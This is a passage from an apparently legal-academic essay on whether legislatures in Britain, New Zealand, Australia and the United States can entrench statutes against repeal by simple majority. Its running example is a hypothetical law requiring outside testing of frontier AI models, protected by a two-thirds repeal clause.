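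This objection is strongest against *Harris* and *Ranasinghe*. In both cases the two-thirds rule came from the instrument that set up the legislature, so neither parliament had bound its successors. *Trethowan* is more useful to R's supporters because the state parliament wrote section 7A itself by simple majority. The higher law only required courts to enforce whatever procedure the parliament had chosen. Britain has no statute that does the same for Westminster, so Jennings's theory depends on an equivalent in the common law.

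In *Trethowan*, the Australian judge Owen Dixon considered what would happen if a British Act required a referendum before its own repeal. He wrote that presenting a repeal bill for assent without a referendum would be unlawful, and that if the monarch assented anyway, the courts "might be called upon to consider" whether Parliament had legislated in the required manner. He did not say how they should answer, and Loveland takes the remark to show only that the point is arguable. Dixon's view that presenting the bill would be unlawful is also open to question. A *Case Comment* in the McGill Law Journal quotes an Australian judge's long-held doubt about the New South Wales court's decision to stop a bill before assent.

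British judges came closest to the theory in *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005). The Parliament Act 1911 lets the Commons and the monarch pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay, originally of two years. The Parliament Act 1949, itself passed without the Lords' consent, cut the delay to one year. In 2004, Parliament used the shorter procedure to ban hunting with dogs. Three supporters of hunting argued that the Commons could not use the 1911 procedure to enlarge its own powers, so both the 1949 Act and the ban were invalid. Nine judges of the House of Lords rejected the argument.

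Some of the judges went further than the case required. Lord Steyn wrote that Parliament could require a two-thirds majority in both houses for specific purposes, and that such a redefinition of Parliament "could not be disregarded". Baroness Hale reasoned that if Parliament can redefine itself "downwards", by removing the need for the Lords' consent, it may also be able to redefine itself "upwards", by requiring a special majority or a referendum. She left that question for "another day". Lord Hope wrote that parliamentary sovereignty is no longer absolute, but also that even the most skilful drafter could not entrench an Act.

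None of these remarks binds a later court. Young (2023), in *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty*, adds that the Parliament Acts made legislation easier to pass, whereas a two-thirds rule would make it harder. Loveland's imaginary court replies that the 1911 Act also created an obstacle, since the Commons must wait before it can bypass the Lords. But that wait applies only to the new route, and bills could still pass through both houses on the same terms as before. R would prevent a simple majority from using that older route. Steyn's remark remains the best British authority for R, but the step from *Jackson* to R is larger than he acknowledged.

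### The two-thirds rule for early elections

Parliament adopted a two-thirds rule in the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011. The Act set general elections five years apart, but allowed an early one if two-thirds of all members of the Commons, 434 out of 650, voted for it. Theresa May easily won such a vote in 2017. Boris Johnson lost three in the autumn of 2019. In the last, 299 members voted in favour and 70 against, but the motion failed because it needed 434 votes.

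The next day his government took a bill setting an election for 12 December through the Commons. The bill needed only a simple majority, and it became law two days later as the Early Parliamentary General Election Act 2019. Parliament repealed the whole 2011 Act in 2022, again by ordinary legislation.

Because Labour had dropped its opposition, the 2019 bill passed its final Commons vote by 438 to 20, which would have been enough to pass a motion under the old rule. But the bill needed fewer votes than a motion, so if Labour had held out, the government could still have passed it with help from smaller parties, while another motion would have failed.

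The case does not directly test R because, as Young points out, the two-thirds rule governed a motion in the Commons and did not restrict how Parliament could make an Act. She makes a similar point about the European Union Act 2011, which Gordon cites as evidence for the manner-and-form theory. That Act restrained the government by requiring a referendum before ministers could ratify certain European treaties. Ministers never had to hold one before Parliament repealed the Act in 2018. Young notes that no British requirement for a referendum or special majority has yet applied to its own repeal, and nobody knows whether a court would enforce one that did.

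### Entrenching a policy

New Zealand has more experience of entrenchment, although its Parliament, like Westminster, has no written constitution above it. The 75 per cent rule in section 268 of its Electoral Act, described in the first section, dates from 1956. Ministers accepted then that they could not legally bind a later Parliament and relied on the clause's moral force. Governments of both main parties have since treated the rule as binding.

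New Zealand's Supreme Court considered section 268 in 2018, in *Ngaronoa v Attorney-General*. Parliament had passed a voting ban for all sentenced prisoners by simple majority, and prisoners argued that it needed a 75 per cent majority. Most of the judges held that section 268 protected the voting age but not the separate rules on who is disqualified from voting. They did not dismiss the claim on the ground that one Parliament can never bind another, as a British court following *Ellen Street* might have done.

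In November 2022 New Zealand's governing Labour Party and the Greens used the same device for an ordinary policy. The bill, part of the Three Waters reform, moved water services from local councils to four new public bodies. Under a Green amendment, only a 60 per cent vote of Parliament or a referendum could change the part that prevented privatisation. Te Ao Māori News' *Three waters bill passes parliament* reports that the minister had sought support for a 75 per cent threshold, but the opposition parties National and Act objected. Parliament's internal rules require an entrenching clause to pass by the same majority it would impose. Labour and the Greens together had about 62 per cent of the seats, enough for the lower threshold.

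Public law academics protested in an open letter. By convention, New Zealand entrenches only core electoral rules, and the academics objected that the water clause entrenched a policy, the NZ Herald reported. The Herald also reported that Labour had gone against legal advice. On 4 December the Leader of the House, Chris Hipkins, called the clause a "mistake" (RNZ, *Three Waters*, 2022). Labour then voted to remove it, and the Greens withdrew their support. The bill passed on 8 December with Labour's votes alone.

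The clause would have been weak even if it had survived. Like section 268, it was not itself entrenched, so a simple majority could have repealed it. It also covered only privatisation, while the opposition had promised to scrap the whole reform. A National-led coalition with about 55 per cent of the seats did so in February 2024.

The Australian state of Victoria took a more formal route. Its constitution is a state Act, and in 2021 the state parliament amended it to ban fracking, a way of extracting gas by injecting fluid into rock. Under the amendment, a later parliament can change the ban only if three-fifths of all members of each house vote for the change.

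Section 6 of the Australia Act casts doubt on whether that requirement binds anyone. It makes a state parliament follow its own special procedures when it passes a law "respecting the constitution, powers or procedure of the Parliament". The bills in *Trethowan* and *Marquet* met that description because they concerned the existence of an upper house and the way voters elect members, whereas a law permitting fracking concerns gas companies. Putting the ban in the constitution probably makes no difference, since "constitution" in section 6 means the parliament's make-up, not everything in a document called a constitution.

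In *West Lakes v South Australia* (1980), a developer claimed that the state parliament could not change an agreement it had approved by statute without the developer's consent. The court rejected the claim. Chief Justice King raised a related concern, that a demanding enough special majority would be an attempt to give up power rather than a rule of procedure. He thought a court might reach that conclusion more readily if the subject was not a fundamental part of the constitution. No court appears to have ruled on Victoria's fracking ban.

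### The model clause in three parliaments

In the United Kingdom, the theory would probably not protect R from the 2031 repeal. Campaigners could cite Steyn and Hale, and the government could answer with Hope and the older cases. Campaigners would also have to overcome British courts' usual refusal to inquire into how Parliament passed an Act.

Better drafting might improve an entrenched procedure's chances in court. Loveland imagines a statute that entrenches Brexit by requiring 400 votes in the Commons and a referendum with 75 per cent turnout and 55 per cent in favour. It also says which court may hear a challenge, who may bring one and what the judges must order, and it lifts the ban on courts questioning proceedings in Parliament. His imaginary Supreme Court enforces the statute. But the judges call their decision a "one-off", and the case for it relies partly on the exceptional importance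 of leaving the European Union. A rule about testing AI models would have a weaker claim to enforcement.

New Zealand has one house, so R would require 80 votes in a Parliament of 120. Its sponsors would need the same 80 votes to pass R, unless they first changed or suspended Parliament's rules. Since R protects itself, a court might have to decide the question that section 268 has so far left open, and *Ngaronoa* suggests that the court would at least hear the argument. The more immediate obstacle is political. Like public ownership of water, P is a policy, and Labour dropped its water clause within weeks, before any court had considered it.

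Victoria offers R firmer legal support, but that support probably protects only R itself, not P. A bill to repeal R would change parliamentary procedure, so section 6 would probably require a two-thirds vote. A bill allowing developers to release frontier models without an outside test would regulate developers, so a simple majority would probably be enough. A government could therefore end outside testing by overriding P, without repealing R.

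## Why can one US Congress not bind the next?

Unlike the British Parliament, Congress works under a written constitution that ranks above its statutes, but no provision in it directly addresses whether a clause like R binds a later Congress. The courts have supplied the rule, mostly in cases about land, public buildings and contracts, and scholars still dispute its constitutional basis.

### From Georgia's land to Rock Creek Park

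The rule entered American law through a lawsuit over a corrupt land sale. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres to four companies for roughly a cent and a half an acre. The companies had bribed most of the legislators who voted for the sale. Voters removed the legislators, and in 1796 the new legislature annulled the sale. The companies had already resold much of the land. One later buyer, Robert Fletcher, sued his seller, John Peck, arguing that Peck had no valid title to sell.

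In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature", at least for general laws. He still ruled for Peck, because Georgia had granted the land and could not take it back from innocent buyers. Notice & Comment's *Dead-Hand Control and “Magical Passwords”* points out that, since the later legislature lost, Marshall's statement was not needed to decide the case.

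The rule mattered more to the result in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879). When Ohio created Mahoning County in 1846, it made the town of Canfield the county seat. The townspeople had to donate a site and pledge $5,000 towards public buildings before the seat could count as "permanently established" there. They did so, and built a courthouse that cost more than $10,000. In 1874 the legislature provided for moving the seat to Youngstown if the county's voters agreed and Youngstown's citizens paid for buildings worth at least $100,000. The voters agreed, and Canfield residents sued, arguing that Ohio had broken a contract.

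They lost because the court held that the location of a county seat is public business, on which every legislature has the same power as its predecessors, and that a state cannot contract this power away. The court added that even if there had been a contract, Ohio would have kept its promise. It had "permanently established" the seat at Canfield by placing it there with the intention that it should stay, just as a person can set up a permanent home and later move.

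*Manigault v. Springs* (1905) is less famous but closer to R, because it concerned a statute that set a procedure for future bills, as R would. The South Carolina statute required advance notice of bills that granted private privileges. The legislature authorised a dam without that notice, and a neighbour objected. The Supreme Court held that the legislature was free to disregard the notice law, which was "not binding upon any subsequent legislature". The decision therefore counts against bringing the manner-and-form theory into American law through an ordinary statute.

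In *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court let Congress put a fire station on land in Washington that an Act of 1890 had "perpetually dedicated" as Rock Creek Park. A later Congress had ordered the city's commissioners to build the station, but lower courts stopped the work. Neighbouring owners argued that they had a right to a permanent park because the government had charged them for the value the park added to their property. Justice Stone wrote that the dedication expressed the will of one Congress, which "does not impose itself upon those to follow". He also found that the 1890 Congress had never tried to give up its power to change the park's use, so he hardly needed the broader statement to decide the case.

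The rule protects later legislation no matter which Congress enacts it, so the usual maxim about successors is slightly misleading. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* quotes the law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who observe that a Congress on one day is the equal of the same Congress on a later day. The Congress that passed P and R could itself repeal both a week later by simple majority.

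### How often courts have struck down an entrenching clause

The Supreme Court appears never to have struck down a statute that required a supermajority for its own repeal. Posner and Vermeule count *Newton* as a decision invalidating an entrenchment, but the statute in that case, the Canfield Act, did not restrict repeal, and the court had a second reason for its decision. Posner and Vermeule themselves say that the court in *Reichelderfer* read the statute in a way that avoided the question.

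Courts have had few chances to go further. Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, reports that an earlier survey by the law professor Julian Eule gave only two examples. One was Canfield, and the other was a vote by Congress in the early 1920s to let a committee's investigation run until the end of the next Congress. Doran doubts that any federal statute truly binds a later majority. Cases may be scarce because of the rule itself, since legislators have little reason to write clauses they expect to fail.

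The *Newton* court relied partly on an Indiana decision that provides more direct evidence. An Act had made a town the seat of Dearborn County "for ever thereafter", but the Indiana court allowed a later legislature to move the seat.

In 2013 Washington State's supreme court struck down a two-thirds requirement much like R. A voter-approved statute had required a two-thirds vote in both houses for any tax increase. Under the state's constitution, a bill becomes law only if a majority of each house's members vote for it, and the court held that a statute could not raise that number. The ruling is the clearest American precedent against R, but it depended on the wording of the state's constitution, and the US Constitution has no identical sentence about ordinary bills. The statute also applied to future tax bills in general, whereas R would protect a particular law from repeal.

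### The contract exception

Marshall's actual decision in *Fletcher* led to the main exception. Article I of the US Constitution forbids any state to pass a law "impairing the Obligation of Contracts", and the Supreme Court has applied this Contracts Clause to states' own contracts. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), it held that New Hampshire could not rewrite a private college's charter, because the charter was a contract.

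A promise to lenders can also bind a state. In 1962, New York and New Jersey promised bondholders of their joint Port Authority that they would limit its spending on loss-making passenger railways. They repealed the promise in 1974 to pay for public transport. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court held New Jersey's repeal unconstitutional. The 1962 legislature had bound the 1974 one, but only to a financial promise made to identifiable lenders.

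Courts limit the exception by reading such promises narrowly. Under the unmistakability rule, a government gives up a sovereign power by contract only if it does so in unmistakable terms. The U.S. Supreme Court applied an early version in *Newton*, quoting a previous case: "Silence is negation, and doubt is fatal to the claim." Similarly, the owners near Rock Creek Park failed because the word "perpetually" described Congress's purpose and was not a promise to them.

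A state keeps some powers even when its legislature has clearly promised not to use them. In 1867 Mississippi's legislature chartered a company to run a lottery for 25 years in return for payments to the state. The state then adopted a new constitution that banned lotteries, and the company claimed its charter still protected it. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court upheld the ban, holding that no legislature can "bargain away the public health or the public morals". The power to require testing of dangerous products belongs to the same class.

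The Contracts Clause binds only the states, but the federal government can still owe money when it breaks a contract. Hundreds of savings institutions failed in the 1980s, and federal regulators persuaded healthier ones to take over some of them. The buyers took on debts that exceeded the assets they acquired. In return, regulators let them count the difference as "goodwill" towards the capital they had to hold. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted this accounting, which left many buyers short of capital.

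Three of the thrifts sued, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. The 1989 law stayed in force, and the remedy was damages. Justice Souter's leading opinion endorsed the maxim that one legislature cannot bind its successors, but found no conflict with it because the regulators had agreed to bear the cost of a change in the law and had not promised to prevent one. For the same reason, he thought the unmistakability rule did not apply.

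A Congress that wanted to protect P could use *Winstar* to make repeal cost money. It might have an agency sign ten-year contracts with testing laboratories, so that a later Congress would have to compensate the laboratories if it abolished the tests. The compensation might be small, because federal contracts usually let the government end them early for its own convenience. A promise to keep P itself in force would add little protection, since a court could read it narrowly or treat it as an attempt to bargain away a safety power. Developers could also use *Winstar* against P, by obtaining contracts that entitled them to compensation if Congress tightened the testing rules.

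### Clauses that require an express reference

Congress rarely tries to prevent repeal, but it often asks later Congresses to be explicit when they override a statute. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, provides that no later statute supersedes certain of its sections "except to the extent that it does so expressly". The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which limits federal burdens on religious practice, applies to every later federal statute unless that statute explicitly excludes it by reference. Notice & Comment found ten provisions in the US Code that use one such formula, "specifically cites". Seven of them concern the disclosure of government information.

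A simple majority can still repeal a law that contains one of these clauses, so the objection to them is weaker than the objection to R. Even so, courts do not enforce them strictly. In *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), a man facing deportation complained that the official who heard his case answered to immigration investigators, contrary to the 1946 Act. A later immigration statute allowed this but did not mention the 1946 Act. The Supreme Court upheld the deportation because the statute's text and the debates over it made Congress's intention clear. Justice Antonin Scalia later wrote that a clear later statute prevails whether or not it contains a "magical password" that an earlier one required.

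The same issue decided how long some drug offenders spent in prison. Until 2010, federal law punished dealers in crack cocaine as severely as people who sold 100 times as much powder cocaine. Congress then cut the ratio to 18 to 1 but did not expressly apply the change to people who had already committed their offences. Under an 1871 statute, a repeal does not cancel penalties already incurred "unless the repealing Act shall so expressly provide". Edward Dorsey had sold 5.5 grams of crack in 2008, and a judge sentenced him a month after the new law took effect. The old law required at least ten years in prison, and the new one set no minimum for that amount.

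In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to give Dorsey the benefit of a new 2010 law. Justice Breyer reasoned that the Congress of 1871 could not bind that of 2010, so the new law needed no express statement if its meaning was otherwise plain. The Court still kept the 1871 statute as an "important background principle of interpretation". Dorsey would probably have lost if that statute's demand for express words had been strictly binding, so the rule against binding successors mattered to the outcome.

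In December 2020, two appeals courts disagreed about whether later Congresses had to follow a drafting rule set by an earlier one. Since 2003, Congress had attached limits on the release of gun-tracing data to its spending bills. A 2009 law required new exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act to cite a particular section of that Act, but later versions of the gun provision did not cite it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, therefore held that the provision created no exemption. One judge dissented, calling the citation requirement an unconstitutional restriction on later Congresses. Less than three weeks later, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that the exemption was valid. It stressed that Congress had re-enacted a long-standing provision, and said the citation rule could still help courts interpret more ambiguous statutes.

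An express-reference clause is most useful when a later law is unclear. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), for example, the Supreme Court applied the 1993 religious freedom law to rules on insurance coverage for contraceptives made under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Affordable Care Act had not excluded the 1993 law, so the two could operate together.

### Budget rules and the Medicare board

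Congress has most often tried to constrain its successors on the budget. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 set procedures for spending and tax bills, but acknowledged that either house may change its own rules at any time. Later statutes set targets or spending limits, backed by automatic cuts. Doran describes how Congress imposed ten years of spending caps in 2011, then relaxed them in 2013, 2015 and 2018. None of these laws barred repeal. Congress hoped that having to vote openly for higher spending would restrain later majorities, but it rarely did.

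Other measures of this kind were more effective. In 1871 Congress declared that the United States would make no more treaties with Native American tribes, and every later Congress has complied. Under a 1990 law on closing military bases, an independent commission's recommendations took effect if the president approved them and Congress did not reject them within 45 days. The next three Congresses followed the procedure. Doran attributes the difference to later Congresses' willingness to comply, since each could have changed the law by majority vote.

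The closest federal counterpart to R was in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Act created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to propose savings in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, whenever spending grew faster than a target. The proposals would take effect unless Congress replaced them with equivalent savings. To protect this arrangement, the Act barred either house from considering a bill that changed the special procedure for the board's proposals. The Senate could waive that bar only by a vote of three-fifths of its members.

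The Act also set out a narrow way to abolish the board. Members had to introduce a joint resolution by 1 February 2017, three-fifths of all members of each house had to vote for it, and it had to become law by 15 August 2017. If these terms were read as the only way to abolish the board, it would have become permanent once the deadline passed.

Congress missed the deadline but abolished the board anyway in the Bipartisan Budget Act of February 2018, which repealed the whole section and also relaxed the spending caps. The bill passed the Senate 71 to 28 and the House 240 to 186. The 2010 Act had required three-fifths of the full House, or 261 votes, for a joint resolution, so the repeal fell 21 votes short of that threshold.

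No court ruled on whether the restrictions were valid, and nobody appears to have claimed in court that the board survived. The episode is therefore evidence about how Congress treats such clauses. It was also an easy test, because no president had ever appointed a member to the board, so there was no record or staff to defend.

### The 60-vote rule in the Senate

A Senate rule gives existing statutes more protection than any of these clauses do. Rule XXII requires the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on most bills, a step called cloture. Forty-one senators can therefore block a bill that a majority supports, a tactic called the filibuster. According to Doran, southern senators used it between 1922 and 1965 to block ten civil rights measures and weaken five others.

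The filibuster applies to new laws and repeals alike, so P would normally need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and so would a bill to repeal it. R's two-thirds requirement would add less protection than it appears to, because it would reduce the number of senators needed to block repeal only from 41 to 34. But the filibuster also makes P harder to pass, and harder to update if its definitions go out of date.

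A majority has several ways round the rule:

- It can change the rule. The text of Rule XXII requires two-thirds of the senators voting to end debate on a rule change. In practice a senator can claim that a simple majority is enough, and 51 senators can uphold that claim as a new precedent. Majorities did this for most presidential nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017.
- It can use budget reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate on certain tax and spending bills. The Senate excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would probably catch a simple repeal of P. Drafters can try to get round this by attaching a policy to money. In 2025 Senate Republicans made a freeze on state AI laws a condition of federal broadband funding, though the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1.
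- It can attack the regulations or the funding. If P left the details of testing to an agency, the Congressional Review Act would let simple majorities cancel recent regulations with the president's signature. Either house could also refuse to fund the agency.

Courts are unlikely to intervene on either side. When the campaign group Common Cause challenged the filibuster, a federal judge dismissed the case, finding no workable standard for reviewing the Senate's rules on debate. Point of Order adds that the cases against entrenchment all concern statutes, and that none extends the principle to a chamber's own rules.

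The 60-vote rule was still in force in early December 2026, but under pressure from both parties. In July, President Trump urged Senate Republicans to abolish it so that they could pass a voter identification bill. They held 53 seats (Phillips, 2026, *The debate over ending the filibuster in the Senate*). Their leader, John Thune, resisted (Elliott, 2026, *John Thune Isn’t Bowing to Trump’s Pressure*). Democrats won the Senate in November and will hold 56 seats from January 2027. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) describes them as divided over what to do about the rule.

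Democratic leaders could lose no more than five of their own votes on a rule change, and at least four members of the caucus have publicly opposed abolishing the filibuster entirely, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Narrower changes, including exceptions for particular kinds of law, have wider support. An exception that covered technology bills would make P easier to pass and just as easy to repeal.

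Trump can also veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house. The veto gives a statute the protection that R is meant to provide, but only while the president opposes its repeal. A sponsor in 2027 cannot know who will be president in 2031 or whether that president will favour repeal.

### The model clause in Congress

Suppose Congress enacts P and R in 2027. In 2031 another Congress repeals both by name, with 230 of 435 votes in the House and 60 of 100 in the Senate, and the president signs the bill. A developer releases an untested model, and people harmed by it sue, arguing that P is still law because neither house reached two-thirds.

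A court might never discuss entrenchment, because the enrolled-bill rule requires judges to accept a bill signed by the presiding officers of both houses as properly passed, without searching the record for a defect in the vote. The Supreme Court adopted that rule in *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892). If a court did reach the question, it would almost certainly apply the later statute. No Supreme Court decision concerns a two-thirds clause, but *Manigault* rejected a statutory limit on how later bills must pass, and *Dorsey* relied on the broader principle that one Congress cannot bind a later one.

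P would be safer against a 2031 law that conflicted with it only by implication, because American judges are reluctant to find implied repeals. Congress could strengthen that reluctance by replacing R with the clause "No later law limits P unless it cites P." The gun-data cases show that judges may disagree about the effect of such a clause, but it would at least give them a reason to preserve the outside test when the later law was unclear.

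Congress could instead make R a rule of each house, so that any member could object to a repeal bill that lacked two-thirds support. That would avoid a direct conflict between two statutes, but a majority could still get around the rule. The House adopts its rules anew every two years and can waive them for a particular bill by simple majority. In the Senate, 51 members could override the rule by setting a new precedent, as a majority did for nominations.

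If a state legislature enacted P and R, the principle in *Newton* would apply, and in Washington a direct precedent would also count against the two-thirds vote. California, New York and Illinois could repeal their AI safety laws by ordinary bills too, unless a state constitution or a voter-approved measure prevented this.

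## Should legislatures be allowed to entrench ordinary statutes?

A British or American court would almost certainly let a simple majority repeal P and R, but the rule it would apply may still be a bad one. Posner and Vermeule argued in 2002 that American law should discard that rule and let legislatures bind their successors. The model clause adapts their example, a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote of each house to lift the ban. Few of their colleagues agreed. Doran names fourteen legal scholars who disagree, and three replies to Posner and Vermeule appeared in 2003 alone.

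At present, the later of two conflicting statutes prevails. Posner and Vermeule would let a legislature make its statute prevail over later ones, but only by including an entrenching clause. A statute without such a clause would remain as easy to repeal as it is today. An entrenched statute would still have to comply with the Constitution, and a constitutional amendment could override it.

### Reasons to bind a later legislature

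Posner and Vermeule's main reason for allowing entrenchment is credible commitment. A government that borrows money for thirty years has to persuade lenders that later legislatures will repay it. If refusing to repay required a two-thirds vote, lenders would take less risk and might accept a lower interest rate. The same reasoning applies to any policy that works only if people expect it to last. One of their examples is welfare reform, since a time limit on payments pushes people to find work only if they believe the government will enforce it.

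Legislators may also want protection from their own future weakness. They might all agree that the country has too many military bases, but each may expect to give in when voters at home demand that the local base stay open. If they could bind themselves in advance, they might all be better off.

Entrenchment can also take a subject off the agenda. Thomas Jefferson thought that laws and constitutions should expire at the end of each generation. James Madison warned him in 1790 that as the date approached, "the most violent struggles" would break out between those who wanted to renew the old laws and those who wanted to change them. Posner and Vermeule see a similar problem in any law that a bare majority might repeal at any moment. If such a law were entrenched, legislators could turn to other business.

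Posner and Vermeule's argument about predictability starts from the ordinary statute, which is already a compromise between stability and flexibility. It outlasts the legislature that passed it, but a majority can repeal it. Congress can choose more flexibility by adding a sunset clause, which ends the statute on a set date unless Congress renews it. Posner and Vermeule want Congress to be able to choose more stability as well.

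Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, adds that majority rule can harm a society even when voters are rational and no minority feels especially strongly, because changing the law is costly. Imagine three voters choosing between two rules. Two would gain 3 each from a switch and the third would lose 3, but adapting to the new rule costs every voter 2. The majority votes to switch because each of its members gains 1 overall, but the third voter loses 5, so the group loses 3. If one voter later changes sides, the new majority switches back for the same reason, and all three have borne the cost of adapting twice to end up where they started. A unanimity requirement would have prevented both changes. Gilbert thinks entrenchment is unnecessary where bargaining is easy, and in this example the third voter could have paid the others not to switch.

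These reasons show that some laws would work better if they were hard to repeal, but they do not support entrenchment in general. As Doran points out, flexibility has value too, and the balance depends on the subject. Lenders want a firm promise, while national security policy has to adapt to events. Government debt is the clearest example of a subject that benefits from firm commitments, but it is also where legislatures least need a new power, because contract law already gives lenders some protection.

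### Does the Constitution forbid it?

The US Constitution does not mention legislative entrenchment. Article I gives Congress "all legislative Powers herein granted", but it does not divide those powers between one Congress and the next. It also lists some traditional limits on legislatures, such as the ban on ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts that were legal at the time. The rule against entrenchment is not on this list, and Posner and Vermeule take its absence as a sign that the rule does not have constitutional force.

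Doran finds weak the argument that Congress may entrench statutes because the Constitution does not prohibit it. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution grants, so the absence of a prohibition does not amount to permission. Posner and Vermeule assume that Congress's general powers include entrenchment. They may be right, but the text of the Constitution does not settle the question.

Goldsworthy argued in 2021 that a special procedure binds the Westminster Parliament only if officials accept it, which suggests another difficulty with arguing from the Constitution's silence. A rule against entrenchment can rest on official acceptance in the United States too, and American judges have repeated such a rule since Marshall's time. If the rule does rest on acceptance, its absence from the text matters less, and Posner and Vermeule need to show that the rule is bad.

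Blackstone and the *Newton* court defended the rule against entrenchment on the ground that successive legislatures have equal authority. Posner and Vermeule reply that if every Congress may bind its successors, every Congress still has the same power. Earlier Congresses would have more influence in practice, but they already do, because they choose first and later ones inherit the results.

This reply answers the formal argument from equality, but it is less convincing about any particular subject. The nineteenth-century judge Thomas Cooley feared that legislatures would remove one subject after another from their successors' control until none was left. Posner and Vermeule answer that changes in technology, society and politics always produce new subjects. That is true, but new subjects don't help a majority that wants to change an old law. If R were binding, the Congress of 2031 could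 entrench whatever it liked about some later invention and still have less control over P than the Congress of 2027 had.

Posner and Vermeule also compare entrenching clauses with sunset clauses, whose validity nobody disputes. An entrenching clause prevents a later Congress from ending a statute by passing an ordinary bill, while a sunset clause prevents it from keeping a statute in force by doing nothing. They consider the two devices mirror images and think it arbitrary to allow only one.

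The comparison fails because a simple majority could pass P again if it expired in 2031, but could not repeal it under R. Posner and Vermeule object that this answer assumes what it has to prove, namely that a later majority is entitled to get its way by passing a bill. They are right that the difference does not prove the rule against entrenchment, but it does give a critic a consistent reason to accept sunset clauses and reject R.

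Defenders of the rule against entrenchment also commonly cite its age. Posner and Vermeule doubt that the tradition was ever uniform, because Parliament and Congress have declared many laws permanent. They also find it "extremely odd" to hold that the practice of past legislatures binds the present one, when the point of that practice is that past legislatures cannot bind later ones.

The paradox disappears if the tradition became part of the Constitution, because everyone agrees that the Constitution binds Congress. Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) argue in *Symmetric Entrenchment* that it did, because the framers adopted the existing Anglo-American practice against entrenchment. Their evidence includes early comments by Madison. Posner and Vermeule cite Madison's 1790 letter to Jefferson for the opposite view, because it recognised laws that a legislature cannot revoke at will. Madison seems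 to have meant laws that contain promises, such as those on public debt. If so, the letter supports the contract exception but is weak evidence for R.

### An amendment by another name

Rappaport and McGinnis also argue that entrenchment would let Congress amend the Constitution by majority vote, bypassing the much harder procedure in Article V. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes an earlier version of their argument, in which they imagine a Senate rule that prohibits tax increases. If that rule bound later Senates, it would work exactly like a constitutional ban on tax increases.

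Posner and Vermeule deny that entrenching a statute is equivalent to amending the Constitution. An amendment can give Congress new powers or abolish a constitutional right, and an entrenched statute can do neither. They regard entrenched statutes as a third kind of law, ranking between ordinary statutes and the Constitution, and see nothing in Article V that forbids it. Article V also guarantees each state an equal vote in the Senate unless that state consents to lose it. Posner and Vermeule ask why a legislature should not bind later legislatures if the framers could bind later framers in this way. Doran answers that the framers' decision to entrench parts of the Constitution implies nothing about whether legislatures may entrench statutes.

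Posner and Vermeule are right that R would not literally be an amendment, but Article V still counts against their view because it makes binding later majorities difficult. To write P into the Constitution, its supporters would need 290 representatives, 67 senators and 38 states. Under Posner and Vermeule's scheme, a simple majority of each house could give P much of the same protection with the president's signature. A constitution could allow both methods, but few people would then seek an amendment for any policy that Congress already had the power to enact. This is the best of the constitutional objections, though it is inferred from the Constitution's structure and not stated in its text.

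### Who would enforce the clause?

Article I also provides that "Each House may determine the Rules of its Proceedings". In *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) consider this sentence the best textual basis for the rule against entrenchment. According to Doran, they imagine an earlier "Congress One" and a later "Congress Two", and argue that the clause guarantees each Congress full authority over how it passes laws. If Congress One could require a two-thirds vote in Congress Two, Congress Two would lose that authority.

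Doran shows that the argument is circular. If Congress One can bind Congress Two, then Congress Two lacks full authority over procedure, but if it cannot, then Congress One lacks full authority because it cannot make a lasting rule. The clause does not settle which Congress should give way. Chemerinsky himself had written in 1997, with the law professor Catherine Fisk, that the clause does not address timing.

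Doran draws a more practical conclusion from the same clause. Each house is the final judge of its own procedure, so a later Congress that ignores R has in effect decided that R does not apply, and that decision is valid because Congress made it. On Doran's view, R might be constitutional, contrary to what Roberts and Chemerinsky argue, and still have no effect on a Congress that did not wish to obey it.

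Posner and Vermeule's defence is weakest on enforcement and evasion. They maintain that a statute passed in breach of R would be illegal, but they take no position on whether courts should refuse to apply it. They argue that law is more than what judges enforce, so a legislature can have a legal duty that no court will enforce. They say only that evasion, such as renaming the park to escape the bicycle ban, is a problem courts and legislatures face with every kind of law.

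*Retrenchment on Entrenchment* (Sterk 2003) argues that this silence about courts makes Posner and Vermeule's whole case incoherent. That goes too far, because a duty can be coherent without being enforced. The Senate, for example, has often followed its debate rules when 51 members could have set them aside. But the silence does undermine the main benefit that Posner and Vermeule claim for entrenchment. A lender who relies on a two-thirds clause wants to know what happens if 55 per cent of a later legislature votes not to repay. If judges would apply the new law, the lender has only a solemn promise, which a legislature can already make under the existing rule.

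If judges would disregard the new law, the commitment becomes credible, but Posner and Vermeule then have to defend the more controversial idea that judges should set aside a current majority's decision because of an old statute that itself passed by a simple majority. Whether entrenchment is worth having therefore depends on whether judges would enforce the old statute over the new one, a question Posner and Vermeule leave open.

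### The democratic objection

Many critics of entrenchment rest their case on democracy more than on any clause of the Constitution. Eule (1987), in *Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate*, describes legislators as agents whom the people appoint for a limited time. Their laws may remain in force after the next election, but they have no authority to stop their successors from repealing those laws. *Temporal Limits on Lawmaking Powers*, an encyclopedia article, argues that voters choose new representatives to give them new directions, which would be futile if the choices of earlier voters still bound those representatives.

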